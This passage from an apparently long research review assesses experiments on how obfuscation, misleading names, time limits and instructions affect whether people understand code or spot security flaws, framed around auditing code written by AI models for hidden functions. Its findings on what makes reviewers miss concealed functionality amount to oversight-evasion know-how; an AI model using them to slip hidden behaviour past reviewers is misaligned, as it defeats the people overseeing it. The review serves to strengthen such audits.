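Regano and colleagues express the effect in odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In their statistical model, layering cut the odds of success more than fivefold compared with the smaller-blocks variant, the weaker variant, and nearly threefold compared with the disguised dispatcher. The two variants did not differ significantly. When most people succeed, odds fall faster than success rates, so a fivefold drop in the odds is a smaller drop in the success rate. Regano and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that layering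 reduced the success rate by three to six times. Even in the quiz, the success rate fell at most from 76% to 33%, a factor of 2.3.

The model also estimates the effect on an individual student, which is larger than the difference between group averages. In the raw totals, the odds fell to about a third.

The paper describes the experiment as the first on layered obfuscation, but *An(other) Exercise in Measuring the Strength of Source Code Obfuscation* (Zhuang, Protsenko and colleagues, 2014) had already tested a combination of techniques. Human analysts worked on programs with overloaded names (one name for several different things), opaque predicates, or both. They too did worse as the level of obfuscation increased.

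Regano and colleagues collected 456 step-by-step reports of how students had worked and analysed the 373 that were coherent. Some students started from the faulty output and traced it back through the code. Others stepped through the program from the beginning with a debugger until something went wrong. Neither approach was clearly better, and obfuscation didn't change which steps students took. Students who succeeded worked in more similar ways than those who failed.

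An auditor cannot trace back from a faulty output if the hidden function has produced no visible fault. The auditor can work forwards, but has to decide what counts as going wrong. The students' task could require little understanding of the program. One student reported noticing a strange constant, failing to work out why it was there, and deleting it, which made the quiz work because the constant was the bug. An auditor could catch a clumsy hidden function the same way, but one written to look like ordinary code would not stand out.

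### Why the time barely changed

Students who fixed the bug in a layered program took about six minutes (14%) longer than those who had the smaller-blocks variant, but only about two minutes longer than those who had the disguised dispatcher. Regano and colleagues call the six-minute difference statistically significant in their results, with a p-value of 0.050, but not significant in their conclusion. The journal version, Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2026), repeats both statements. The threshold was 0.05, and the printed estimate and its standard error put the p-value just below it. Either way, the data are consistent with a delay of anywhere from almost zero to about twelve minutes.

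More importantly, those minutes probably badly understate how much harder the layered code was, because the analysis timed only the successful attempts. Most of the failed attempts lasted until the time limit, so their times are censored.

Suppose five students would need 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes to fix a program, and layering doubles each time. With a 70-minute limit, all five fix the easier version, taking 40 minutes on average. Only the first two fix the layered version, in 40 and 60 minutes. The average time of successful students rises by a quarter, from 40 to 50 minutes, although every student needs twice as long.

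Regano and colleagues conclude that complexity prevents some people from succeeding but does little to slow down those who succeed. In an appendix, they also suggest that some of the students who failed might have succeeded with more time. If so, survival analysis of all 304 attempts would give a better estimate of the delay, because it would treat those failures as attempts that needed longer than the limit. But they suspect that other students had no idea how to approach the task, in which case more time would not have helped them. Students failed 39% of tasks and disagreed that they had had enough time on 22%, so some of those who failed evidently did not think they were short of time. This hints that both kinds of failure occurred.

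Obfuscation can affect measured time. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2016) tested a technique that merges several variables into one, and Regano and colleagues report that attacks in that experiment took six times as long. The renaming experiments also show a large effect on comprehension tasks, where time more than doubled and accuracy hardly fell.

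The time limits probably explain the contrast. Students had two hours for four Java tasks, and most correct answers to the comprehension questions took well under half an hour, so they could slow down and still finish. Successful C students needed around 40 minutes out of 70, so many of those who slowed down ran out of time and counted as failures. The same code could therefore lead to longer completion times in one experiment and more failures in another. Code reviewers rarely have an official time limit, but they eventually stop and move on to other work, so difficult code will tend to cause missed functions more than long reviews.

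The C programs also ranked differently by time than by success. Students who fixed tic-tac-toe took 11 minutes longer than those who fixed the quiz, but about 65% of attempts at tic-tac-toe succeeded, against 51% for the quiz. (The paper's text states that the odds of success were better for the quiz, but its coefficients and success rates show the reverse.) Someone judging by time alone would have picked the wrong program as the one students were most likely to fail to fix.

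### Whether code size predicts success

Regano and colleagues tested whether a simple count of lines could predict how well people understand a program, which would remove the need to recruit students. They replaced program and treatment in their statistical model with the number of lines, then compared the two models by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model with the number of lines scored 0.894 and the model with program and treatment scored 0.897, a difference well within chance.

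These scores make code size look like a better predictor than it is. Both models also included a term for each student, so their scores could also reflect differences in skill between students. Ranking the same attempts using only the nine success rates in the table above gives a score of at most about 0.69. Most of the score above that probably came from the student terms, which don't help in judging a new program.

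Still, the relationship between size and success was strong. According to the model, every additional 100 lines cut the odds of success by about 27%. This is equivalent to about a 24-fold cut per 1,000 lines, though no two programs differed in length by that much. Size had no detectable effect on how long successful students took, as would be expected if the slowest attempts were missing.

However, the layered version was by far the longest in all three programs. It also had the most branches and the highest cyclomatic complexity, and the three metrics correlated so closely that Regano and colleagues could use any of them. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether layering worked because it combined two techniques or because it produced more code.

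In the Java experiments, program length did not predict students' success. Students completed far fewer changes when the code had been renamed, although renaming left its length unchanged. Opaque predicates added about 2,600 lines to each program, more than tripling its length. If the estimate from the C programs applied here, the odds of success would have fallen several thousandfold. Instead, students completed 79% of the changes with opaque predicates and 66% without them.

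An older experiment also counts against the metrics. Sutherland and colleagues gave ten students several compiled C programs to analyse and modify, as Ceccato and colleagues noted in 2008. The students' success was related to their experience, but the researchers found no correlation between success and the complexity metrics of the source code. They could easily have missed a correlation with only ten students, and source code metrics may matter less to people working on the compiled program.

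These results may be compatible if extra lines do harm when a reader has to work through them. Each extra case in flattened code gives the reader more to piece together, while branches behind opaque predicates are easier to ignore once running the program has shown that they do nothing. Size would then be a reasonable warning sign when two versions differ mainly in how much relevant code there is to follow, but a poor one when they differ in names or dead code. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. Size also predicted success in fixing a known, visible bug, whereas a reviewer may spend longer on a large program without knowing which of its lines are relevant.

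### Whether students can stand in for professionals

Researchers use students largely because they are easier to recruit. Regano and colleagues point out that professional hackers are rare, expensive and often unwilling to be observed at work. Recruiting 152 of them for an experiment is hardly feasible, and an experiment with nine could reliably detect only a very large effect.

Ceccato and colleagues defend the use of students on the grounds that many hackers are not very different from the best students. The 2025 version of the C study likewise assumed that top students solve problems about as well as hackers do. In the journal version, Regano and colleagues replaced that assumption with a more modest one from a 2018 debate among software engineering researchers. They assumed that top students can be suitable substitutes for professionals in a controlled laboratory experiment measuring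 relative effects. On this view, students may be slower than professionals and fail more often, but the version of a program that is harder for students will also be harder for professionals.

Most of the students in Torino had at least a year of experience in C, 87% could use a debugger, and one in five had worked as a programmer, but only about one in ten had three months or more of experience in reverse engineering. Their scores on two tests of C were related to success but explained little of it, and some students who had passed the screening seemed unable to get started. All of them received two extra points out of 30 in their exam for working diligently, whether or not they succeeded. This arrangement was fair to the students, but it rewarded persistence less than a real attack does and may have added to the failures.

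The modest defence depends on obfuscation affecting beginners and experts to a similar degree. Experienced programmers in Hänsch and colleagues' experiment lost part of their lead on obfuscated code, which is a reason to doubt this. In the malware study by Yakdan and colleagues, however, the professionals' lead over the students was larger with Hex-Rays (23 percentage points) than with the more readable DREAM++ (15). The professionals' familiarity with Hex-Rays may explain that, and they had less room to improve on the clearer code. Less readable code was harder for everyone in both studies, but the results conflict on whether expertise matters more or less as code gets harder, so a percentage measured with students is not a safe estimate for professionals.

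Hackers may be the wrong comparison for audits. Ceccato and colleagues saw no point in testing professional software developers because they were studying attacks. But the person who reviews a model's code will often be a developer with little training in reverse engineering. Such a reviewer may be more like a Master's student than a professional hacker, and will usually know much more than either about what the program is supposed to do.

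## Predicting the output of code with misleading names or rearranged control flow

A student who fails to change an obfuscated program may have been unable to find the right lines, understand them or edit them. Predicting the output of a short function requires no searching or editing, so the result depends mostly on how well people can follow the code. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used this task to test renaming and control-flow changes, separately and together. It compared the obfuscated versions with clear code, which the C experiment on layered obfuscation did not do.

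### Five versions of twenty functions

Fifty computer science undergraduates each answered 12 questions in a single 75-minute session, giving 600 answers. For each question, they read a Python or JavaScript function and predicted what it would return for a specific input. They had pencil and paper but could not run the code or look anything up. Fourteen students had no experience with Python, and 16 had none with JavaScript.

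The researchers took ten functions per language from HumanEval-X, a collection of short programming problems. Each function had fewer than 15 lines and a cyclomatic complexity between 4 and 8. Every function came in five versions, and no student saw more than one version of the same function.

The original version kept the variable names but called the function `myFunct`, because a name like `bubblesort` would have let students skip reading the code. For the version with meaningless names, an obfuscation tool renamed the variables, changing `letter` to `var_bc5a` in one Python function. Feitelson warns that readers struggle to tell apart names that differ by only a couple of characters, so this version may test more than the effect of removing meaning from the names.

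For the version with misleading names, the researchers drew real names at random from a large collection of other people's functions. They took all the names for one function from the same subject area so that they would be plausible together. For example, `fibfib`, which computes a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous three, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

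The fourth version had altered control flow, which meant different things in the two languages. The Python tool used control-flow flattening. The JavaScript tool hid simple operations, such as comparing two values, behind functions with meaningless names. Applied to the summing function from the first section, it would produce something like this:

```javascript
const kQz = {
    mTr: (x, y) => x <= y,
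    bLe: (x, y) => x + y
};
function myFunct(limit) {
    let total = 0x0;
    for (let i = 0x1; kQz['mTr'](i, limit); i++) {
        total = kQz['bLe'](total, i);
    }
    return total;
}
```

The loop is still visible, but a reader has to look up what each operation does. Numbers also appear in hexadecimal, so 1 becomes `0x1`. Some students gave answers such as "0x0", and Feitelson lists unusual number notations among the features that mislead readers. The notation may therefore have caused part of the difficulty. The fifth version combined meaningless names with altered control flow.

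### How far accuracy fell

| Version | Both languages | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 of 131 (40.5%) | 29 of 67 (43%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| Meaningless names | 41 of 106 (38.7%) | 10 of 47 (21%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| Misleading names | 46 of 121 (38.0%) | 16 of 61 (26%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Altered control flow | 42 of 123 (34.1%) | 16 of 62 (26%) | 26 of 61 (43%) |
| Names and control flow | 37 of 119 (31.1%) | 10 of 63 (16%) | 27 of 56 (48%) |

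Students got most questions wrong even when the code was clear. One reason is that a correct prediction can take a lot of arithmetic. For `fibfib` with an input of 14, reaching the answer of 927 takes twelve additions from the starting values. Only one of the 12 students who saw the original or the misleading names got it right. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the wrong answers, many of them small numbers, as guesses based on a quick impression. But a student could also understand the function and not want to do the sums.

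Across both languages, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower for the combined version than for the original. A rough way to judge whether chance could explain this is to divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. If obfuscation made no difference, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. For both languages together, z is about 1.55, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 2 percentage points to a fall of 21. So the overall decline, the paper's headline result, could well be due to chance.

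The evidence for a fall in JavaScript is much stronger. Accuracy dropped by 27 points (z = 3.6, interval about 13 to 42 points). In Python it rose by 11 points (z = 1.2, interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 28).

This simple test treats all the answers as independent, but each student gave 12 of them, and some students are better than others. Answers about the same function also tend to be similar. A few JavaScript functions that became very hard could account for much of the drop, and a different ten functions might have produced a smaller one. A statistical model with terms for each student and each function would handle both problems better.

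The data also do not show which kind of obfuscation does more harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that control-flow changes do harm more reliably, and in one summary they apply this to JavaScript specifically. But in their JavaScript results, accuracy was slightly lower with meaningless names (21% correct) than with altered control flow (26%), a difference well within chance.

They also grouped the functions by cyclomatic complexity. In JavaScript, accuracy fell as complexity rose, but in Python it was highest for the middle group. With ten functions per language, each group can contain only three or four, so these results add little to the earlier evidence on whether metrics predict difficulty.

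### Why Python and JavaScript differed

Obfuscation lowered accuracy in JavaScript and, if anything, raised it in Python. By the same rough method, the difference between the two changes has a z-score of 3.2, so it is probably real for this set of functions.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to make wrong assumptions, and that removing them made students read the code. In one function, students who saw the original names tended to give the right text but forget that the function returns a list. Students who saw meaningless names such as `var_bc5a` made this mistake less often. The explanation is plausible, but the rise from 38% to 53% with meaningless names has a z of only 1.7.

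The difference between the Python and JavaScript results may have little to do with the language itself, because the two sets of questions used different functions and different obfuscation tools. Isolating the effect of the language would require comparing the same functions, obfuscated in the same way, in both languages.

Experience helped in Python, where students who had never used the language got 32% right and those with more than a year's experience got 52%. The figures for JavaScript were 25% and 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. More experienced students did better on the original JavaScript, but their advantage shrank when the code was obfuscated. Hänsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group.

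### What the response times show

Students took 140 seconds on average to answer a question about original code and about a minute longer when it was obfuscated. The extra time was roughly the same for every kind of obfuscation, so it did not distinguish renaming alone from the combined version. Renaming added a minute, while overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points. In the Java experiments, renaming also slowed comprehension without making it significantly less accurate. At these speeds, 12 questions take less than 40 of the 75 minutes, so most students had time to slow down.

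Wrong answers clustered below 50 seconds, and correct ones became common only after that. Some students may have guessed. *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* points out that rapid guessing makes slower answers look better by comparison. But the longest times, up to 20 minutes for one question, were also mostly for wrong answers.

Within most versions, correct answers were faster than wrong ones. When the languages are combined, however, the median time is longer for correct answers (143 seconds) than for wrong ones (127 seconds). This is because Python questions took longer and students got more of them right, so Python accounts for 63% of the correct answers but only 43% of the wrong ones.

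Misleading names were the exception, with correct answers taking longer than wrong ones in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues infer that hasty readers trusted the names, while careful readers ignored them and traced the values. They report no significance test for this difference, and the JavaScript result rests on only 16 correct answers. If the difference holds up, a quick verdict could mean either that accurate names made the code easy to read or that misleading names fooled the reviewer, and time alone would not distinguish the two.

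### Fast and slow thinking, or easy and hard questions

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results with a popular theory that divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. On this account, programmers normally use System 1 to recognise familiar names and patterns. Obfuscation removes or corrupts these cues, so readers must switch to System 2 and trace the code step by step.

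The account is hard to test with these data because it can explain almost any result. Quick correct answers count as fluent recognition, quick wrong ones as failed intuition, slow correct ones as careful tracing, and slow wrong ones as confusion. The experiment recorded how long students took, which is not direct evidence of how they were thinking.

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how inferring people's thought processes from their response times can go wrong. In one experiment, 25 people chose between selfish and generous ways of dividing money. They made selfish choices faster, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, so it was not good evidence that selfishness is intuitive. In another game, the researchers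 could make selfish choices faster than generous ones, slower, or equally fast by varying the personal cost of generosity. In the same way, the mix of easy and hard functions in a code-reading experiment could determine whether fast reading appears to reflect skill or carelessness.

A simpler explanation comes from ordinary exams. Lyu and Bolt (2024), in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time Residuals*, analysed a mathematics test taken by 5,929 people. People spent longest on questions they had about an even chance of getting right. They were quicker on questions they were likely to get right, and also on questions they were likely to get wrong, presumably because they gave up on those.

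If students treat code the same way, those who answer quickly will mostly have understood the function when it is easy and given up when it is hard. That would explain, without assuming that students switch between two kinds of thinking, why the fastest answers were among the most accurate for the original Python code and among the least accurate for the combined JavaScript version.

Lyu and Bolt's pattern does not explain why accuracy often fell again among the slowest answers, but the evidence for that fall is weak. Dividing 600 answers by language, version and five speed bands leaves an average of 12 in each group. If six out of 12 are right, the true rate could be from about 20% to 80%.

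Difficulty alone does not easily explain why correct answers were slower than wrong ones for code with misleading names. Difficulty can sometimes have this effect. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, correct answers were faster than errors on easy questions but slightly slower on the hardest. But students in the code-reading experiment did worse with altered control flow than with misleading names, and their correct answers there were not generally slower. This supports the idea that misleading names mislead hasty readers in particular.

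Evidence from other questions with tempting wrong answers supports that idea less. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, even though people who rush should do much worse on its puzzles, which have an obvious but wrong answer.

Even if slowing down helps, it need not involve a different kind of thinking. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between stocks using advice from experts of varying reliability. They told some people to decide quickly and intuitively, and others to take their time. The second group took longer and made better choices, but the same model of decision-making best described most people in both groups.

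A better experiment on code would likewise control how long participants read instead of only recording it. If misleading names cause errors when people hurry, extra reading time should improve accuracy more for code with those names than for code with meaningless ones. The result would be useful for audits whichever theory of thinking is right, because a company can require reviewers to spend longer on a file.

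### Misleading names and professional developers

Random names are fairly mild deceptions, because a reader who sees `smoothArea` adding up three numbers will probably soon stop trusting the name. Feitelson describes a more dangerous example from an older experiment, where a variable called `max` held the smallest number found so far. The only clue was its large starting value, which a reader who believed the name would think was a mistake.

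Plausible names can also mislead by accident. In the study of real library functions mentioned earlier, *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) tested nine professional developers with 3 to 20 years of experience. One function replaces individual characters in a text, using parameters called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start said the parameters alone made the purpose fairly clear, and thought the function replaced one string with another. One changed his mind after reading further, but the other two kept the wrong answer.

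Everyone who began with single letters in place of the names answered correctly, in 8 to 12 minutes. The group with the original names took 4.5 to 10 minutes, but half of their answers were wrong. The comparison involves very few people, but it resembles the student result in that the names made readers quicker and less accurate.

Good names made developers faster and more accurate. They took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a function that reverses part of an array when it had its original names, compared with 7 to 19 minutes when they began with single letters. Everyone who began with letters missed that the range excludes its last position, although the code subtracts 1 there, and noticed only when they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`. A bland or misleading name could presumably keep a reader from noticing such a detail, which is a more realistic worry for an audit than a name that makes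 no sense.

Names also affect how quickly developers find faults. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers looked for a defect in short pieces of code. They found mistakes in what the code did about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. Descriptive names gave no such advantage for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the code in depth.

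Nguyen and colleagues did not ask students how confident they were, so their results cannot show whether misleading names cause confident mistakes. Avidan and Feitelson did ask the developers in their study. On one function, developers grew more confident as they saw more of the original names, even when their answers stayed the same. On another, developers who had worked out the function's purpose with only single-letter names were hesitant, with one putting his confidence at 60% and another at 80%. These few remarks come from a small study, but they suggest that familiar names can raise confidence without improving understanding.

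### Whether language models could stand in for readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. If code that is hard for people were also hard for language models, researchers could use the models to estimate the difficulty of thousands of programs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested this by giving seven small models all five versions of the same 20 functions, with a range of prompts.

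They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and the students rank the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The other three had correlations of 0.10 or less.

Noise probably lowers these figures, because only about six students answered each version of each function. But students and models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with obfuscation. For example, both can guess the output of a function more easily if it returns true or false than if it returns a long list. Phi-4 Mini, the model that best matched the students, got only about 4% of the answers right, so its ranking depends on few correct answers. A stricter test would measure whether obfuscation makes the same functions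 harder for models as for people, after adjusting for each function's original difficulty.

The most accurate model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 58% accuracy on the original JavaScript to 46% on the combined version, but only from 70% to 67% in Python. This suggests that the JavaScript versions were harder to follow, whatever the students' habits. But the evidence is mixed, because the next best model lost more accuracy in Python than in JavaScript.

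On a separate set of 50 functions, the models generally wrote longer chains of reasoning as the obfuscation became heavier. The students were slower on obfuscated code than on unobfuscated code, but took about the same time for every obfuscated version. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a doubtful substitute for human reading time.

Le and colleagues also note that no model matched the most experienced students, who did better with misleading names (15 of 27 answers correct, or 56%) than with the original ones (17 of 42, or 40%). With so few answers, the students' improvement could easily be chance, in which case it doesn't show a real difference between them and the models.

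Using a leading model would create a different problem, because it could probably trace most functions of this length correctly and would then make too few mistakes to show which code people get wrong. Researchers would have to choose a model that makes human-like mistakes, and one that resembles undergraduates on 15-line functions might not resemble professional reviewers on a large program.

Researchers can also look for confusing code without counting wrong answers. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) measured a language model's perplexity, which is how unexpected each piece of code is to the model. Perplexity rose at the same places where programmers showed neurophysiological signs of confusion, and larger rises came with stronger signs. Perplexity could help researchers choose which passages to test on people, but it does not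 measure what share of readers would misunderstand them.

The standard for replacing human participants is much higher. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), a model's responses should be indistinguishable from those of the people it represents. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) summarises earlier warnings that treating model and human responses as equivalent can make participants seem more alike than they are. That would be a serious error in a study of audits, because several reviewers are more likely than one to find a hidden function only if they do not all make the same mistakes.

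## Finding a problem that nobody has pointed to

In an output-prediction test, the experimenter picks the input and the reader follows it through the code. A reviewer has to think of the inputs too. Consider a method that books vacation days:

```java
void bookVacation(Employee e, int days) {
    e.setDaysLeft(e.getDaysLeft() - days);
}
```

The code is easy to understand. Anyone who reads Java can see that an employee with 20 days left who books 5 will have 15, and that booking −5 leaves 25. The flaw is that the code accepts negative numbers, which a reader will notice only by wondering what happens if somebody enters one.

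Improper input validation means failing to check that input is safe to process. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how often developers notice it when nobody has told them to look.

### A code review with one security flaw

The researchers recruited 146 people through web forums, social media and their own contacts. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience, and 64% reviewed code every day. The invitation described a study of code review and did not mention security.

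Each participant reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. Eighty people, chosen at random, got a version open to SQL injection, in which the program pastes a user's text straight into a database query, so a crafted entry can change what the query does. The other 66 got a version that let users gain an advantage by entering a negative quantity. Checking the input would fix either flaw, but only SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable look. Both versions also contained an ordinary corner-case bug to check whether participants were making an effort.

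After the review, the researchers told participants that the study was about security and asked about their knowledge of the subject. They then said that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its type or location, and invited anyone who didn't think they had already found it to look again.

| Flaw | Found unprompted | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
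| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |
| Total | 66 of 146 (45%) | 20 of the other 80 (25%) | 60 of 146 (41%) |

The share of people who found SQL injection unprompted was about three times as high. The paper describes it as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio.

### What the warning separated

The participants reviewed the same code both times and had not learned any more Java in between, so the 20 who succeeded at the second attempt could apparently follow the code well enough at the first. Most of those who found the SQL injection late said they had needed a reminder to think about security, and one said they had mainly been checking for good programming practice. Reviewers can therefore miss a flaw in code they understand, and a comprehension test would not predict such misses.

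It is less clear how many of the 20 found the flaw because of the warning. Everyone who looked again also had more time and had just answered questions about security, and no comparison group took a second look without a warning. Braz and colleagues report a highly significant result from McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who improved with the number who got worse. But people who had already found the flaw could not get worse, so the comparison was 20 to 0, and the result would have been significant even if only six people had found the flaw on the second look.

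The warning did little to help people find the quantity flaw. Forty-five people knew that 145 lines of code contained a vulnerability and still did not find it. Ten blamed a lack of attention and six a lack of knowledge or experience. Eight had found the corner-case bug and thought it was the vulnerability.

The experiment did not ask for confidence ratings, so those eight people are among the few clues to how confident reviewers were. They were wrong about what they had found, and anyone who made that mistake during the first review could skip the second, believing the job was done. The published counts don't separate people who skipped it from people who looked again and failed. Three others had noticed the SQL injection the first time but were not confident that it was a real problem until the warning convinced them. Asking reviewers for their doubts as well as their findings would help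 in an audit. Eleven people are far too few to show whether confidence generally tracked accuracy.

Every version of the change contained a vulnerability, so the experiment also could not measure a false-alarm rate. Some participants who found the flaw late may have become better at spotting it, while others may only have become more willing to report anything odd.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

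A later experiment made the missing comparison by giving participants different instructions from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review a 160-line Java change that registers users for a web service. The code contained two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

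One group received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, but not whether there were any. The other two groups also received a checklist. One got a general list of 22 items, and the other got a short list of seven items that all applied to this change.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
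| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, short checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

One sentence about security, with the code unchanged, made far more difference than most of the obfuscations in the earlier experiments. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment dropped out before the end, which could have made the groups less comparable but seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

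Logging the password is the closest these experiments come to hidden functionality. Registering a user does not require it, and a description of the feature would probably not mention it. Only one of the 33 reviewers without instructions noticed it, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers appearing in logs.

The weak algorithm was a different sort of problem because the code named it explicitly. A reader who didn't know that MD5 is unsafe could understand every line and still miss the flaw. Ten of the uninstructed reviewers said they missed it because they lacked knowledge or experience.

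Neither checklist had a significant benefit over the plain instruction, although both included items that matched the two flaws. The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. For the weak algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for the short checklist's added benefit runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. But even with a relevant checklist item, more than half the reviewers missed the password in the log, so inattention to security cannot fully explain why they missed it.

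The relevant figures for a formal audit are those for instructed reviewers, since an auditor knows what the job is. A developer who glances over a model's code before merging it is more like the reviewers who had no instructions.

Asking such developers whether they check for security problems would not help much. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 people with code review experience. Nine mentioned security when asked what kinds of issues they focus on, but after the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. Reviewers' comments suggest that the first answer is more accurate. Di Biase and colleagues found that only 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project were about security, as cited in *SeRe* (2026), a paper that presents a dataset of security-related reviews.

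### Which defects slipped through at Chromium OS

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that occur naturally. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real flaws in Chromium OS, the open-source basis for Google's ChromeOS. They used a case-control design, looking back for differences between 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. The ratio between the two groups can be compared across types of defect, but it is not the project's detection rate, because the researchers collected the groups separately.

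| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of it. A hidden function whose parts look harmless on their own would belong to the second kind.

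The sampling method exaggerates this 53 to 0 contrast. The caught defects came from searching review comments for 105 keywords, including "race" and the names of several dangerous functions. The missed defects came from security bugs that somebody later reported and fixed. If a reviewer overlooked a dangerous function and it never caused trouble, it would appear in neither group.

Work by Yu and colleagues offers some support, though. According to *SeRe*, they also found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed SQL injection. In the 2021 experiment, nearly two-thirds of the participants did find an SQL injection, but the vulnerable query was fully visible in a 137-line change.

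Paul and colleagues then used a statistical model to see which features of a change and its reviewers were associated with catching a defect. The number of directories the change touched explained the most, and each additional directory was associated with about 24% lower odds of a catch. Reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before. The odds were 4.55 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more alert, much as the instruction did in the 2022 experiment. Bug fixes may also differ from other changes in ways the model did not account for.

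Reviewers were slightly more likely to catch defects in files with higher cyclomatic complexity. This does not show that complexity helps reviewers, because the model did not control for the type of defect, and the synchronisation errors that reviewers were good at catching may be more common in complex files. Still, potency formulas treat cyclomatic complexity as a measure of how confusing code is, and the reviewers here did not miss defects more often in files that scored higher on it.

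A reviewer approved each of the 374 faulty changes, but the records don't show how confident the reviewer was.

### Whether experience, more reviewers or more time help

In the Chromium OS project, reviewers who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch a security defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers get tired or hurry, or that finding security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The project may also have sent its trickiest changes to its most experienced people.

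The 2021 experiment rules out that last possibility because everyone reviewed the same code, and its result was different. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw, as were those who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. These habits seem to matter more than seniority, although participants reported them themselves, after learning that the study was about security.

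*Junk code* (2024) describes an online experiment in which practitioners from industry and universities tried to spot junk code, meaning instructions that serve no purpose in a program but can help malware get past automatic detectors. Experience in software development affected how well they did, while experience in cybersecurity contributed little, possibly because recognising pointless code requires a sense of what a normal programmer would write. If auditing a model's code is similar, an experienced developer could be a better choice than a malware specialist. The short abstract gives no numbers, so the size of either effect is unknown.

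The same experiment found that extra time did not help much, because participants mostly spotted junk code early or not at all. *Can You See It?* (Soi, Regano and colleagues, 2024) very likely describes the plan for this study. If so, the result surprised the researchers, who had expected both time and expertise to improve detection. They also planned to set longer time limits for more complex snippets. If they kept to that, participants had the most time on the hardest code, which could hide a real benefit of extra time. Under the plan, participants would be asked whether a snippet contained junk code and which part gave it away, but not to rate their confidence.

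Elsewhere, longer reviews were associated with better detection, both at Chromium OS and, in the 2022 experiment, for the password in the log. The association was not significant for the weak algorithm, nor for the flaws in the 2021 experiment. Finding a flaw can itself make a review longer, because the reviewer has to write a comment about it. At Chromium OS, review time was measured from the start of the review until the project accepted or abandoned the change, so it included the time the author spent on repairs. These results therefore don't show that reviewers would find more flaws if they were made to spend another half an hour on a file.

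Adding reviewers made no detectable difference at Chromium OS either. *SeRe* reports a similar finding by Thompson and Wagner, who analysed 3,126 open-source projects. Projects with thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers had little effect. Extra reviewers help most when they search independently, whereas colleagues who share a review may leave security to one another. In the 2022 experiment, three people in the group without instructions said the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

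### When half of the programs are harmless

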